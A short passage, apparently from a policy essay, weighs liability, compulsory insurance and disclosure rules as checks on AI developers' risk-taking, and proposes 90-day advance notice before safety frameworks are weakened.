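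Liability would help most with accidents that a developer could afford to pay for. If an accident would cost the company $200 billion in damages, a profit-seeking owner would accept a delay that cost $17 billion if it lowered the chance of the accident by more than 8.5 percentage points. Liability would do much less to prevent a catastrophe whose damages exceeded the company's whole value. Compulsory insurance could add to the money available for damages and give insurers a reason to inspect the company, but no insurer could cover the worst cases.

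More disclosure would narrow the gap least, because it leaves the decision with the same people. States could make disclosure more useful with a small change, requiring developers to announce any weakening of their safety frameworks 90 days before it takes effect instead of up to 30 days afterwards. Regulators, employees and mission guardians would then have time to object while the old framework was still binding.
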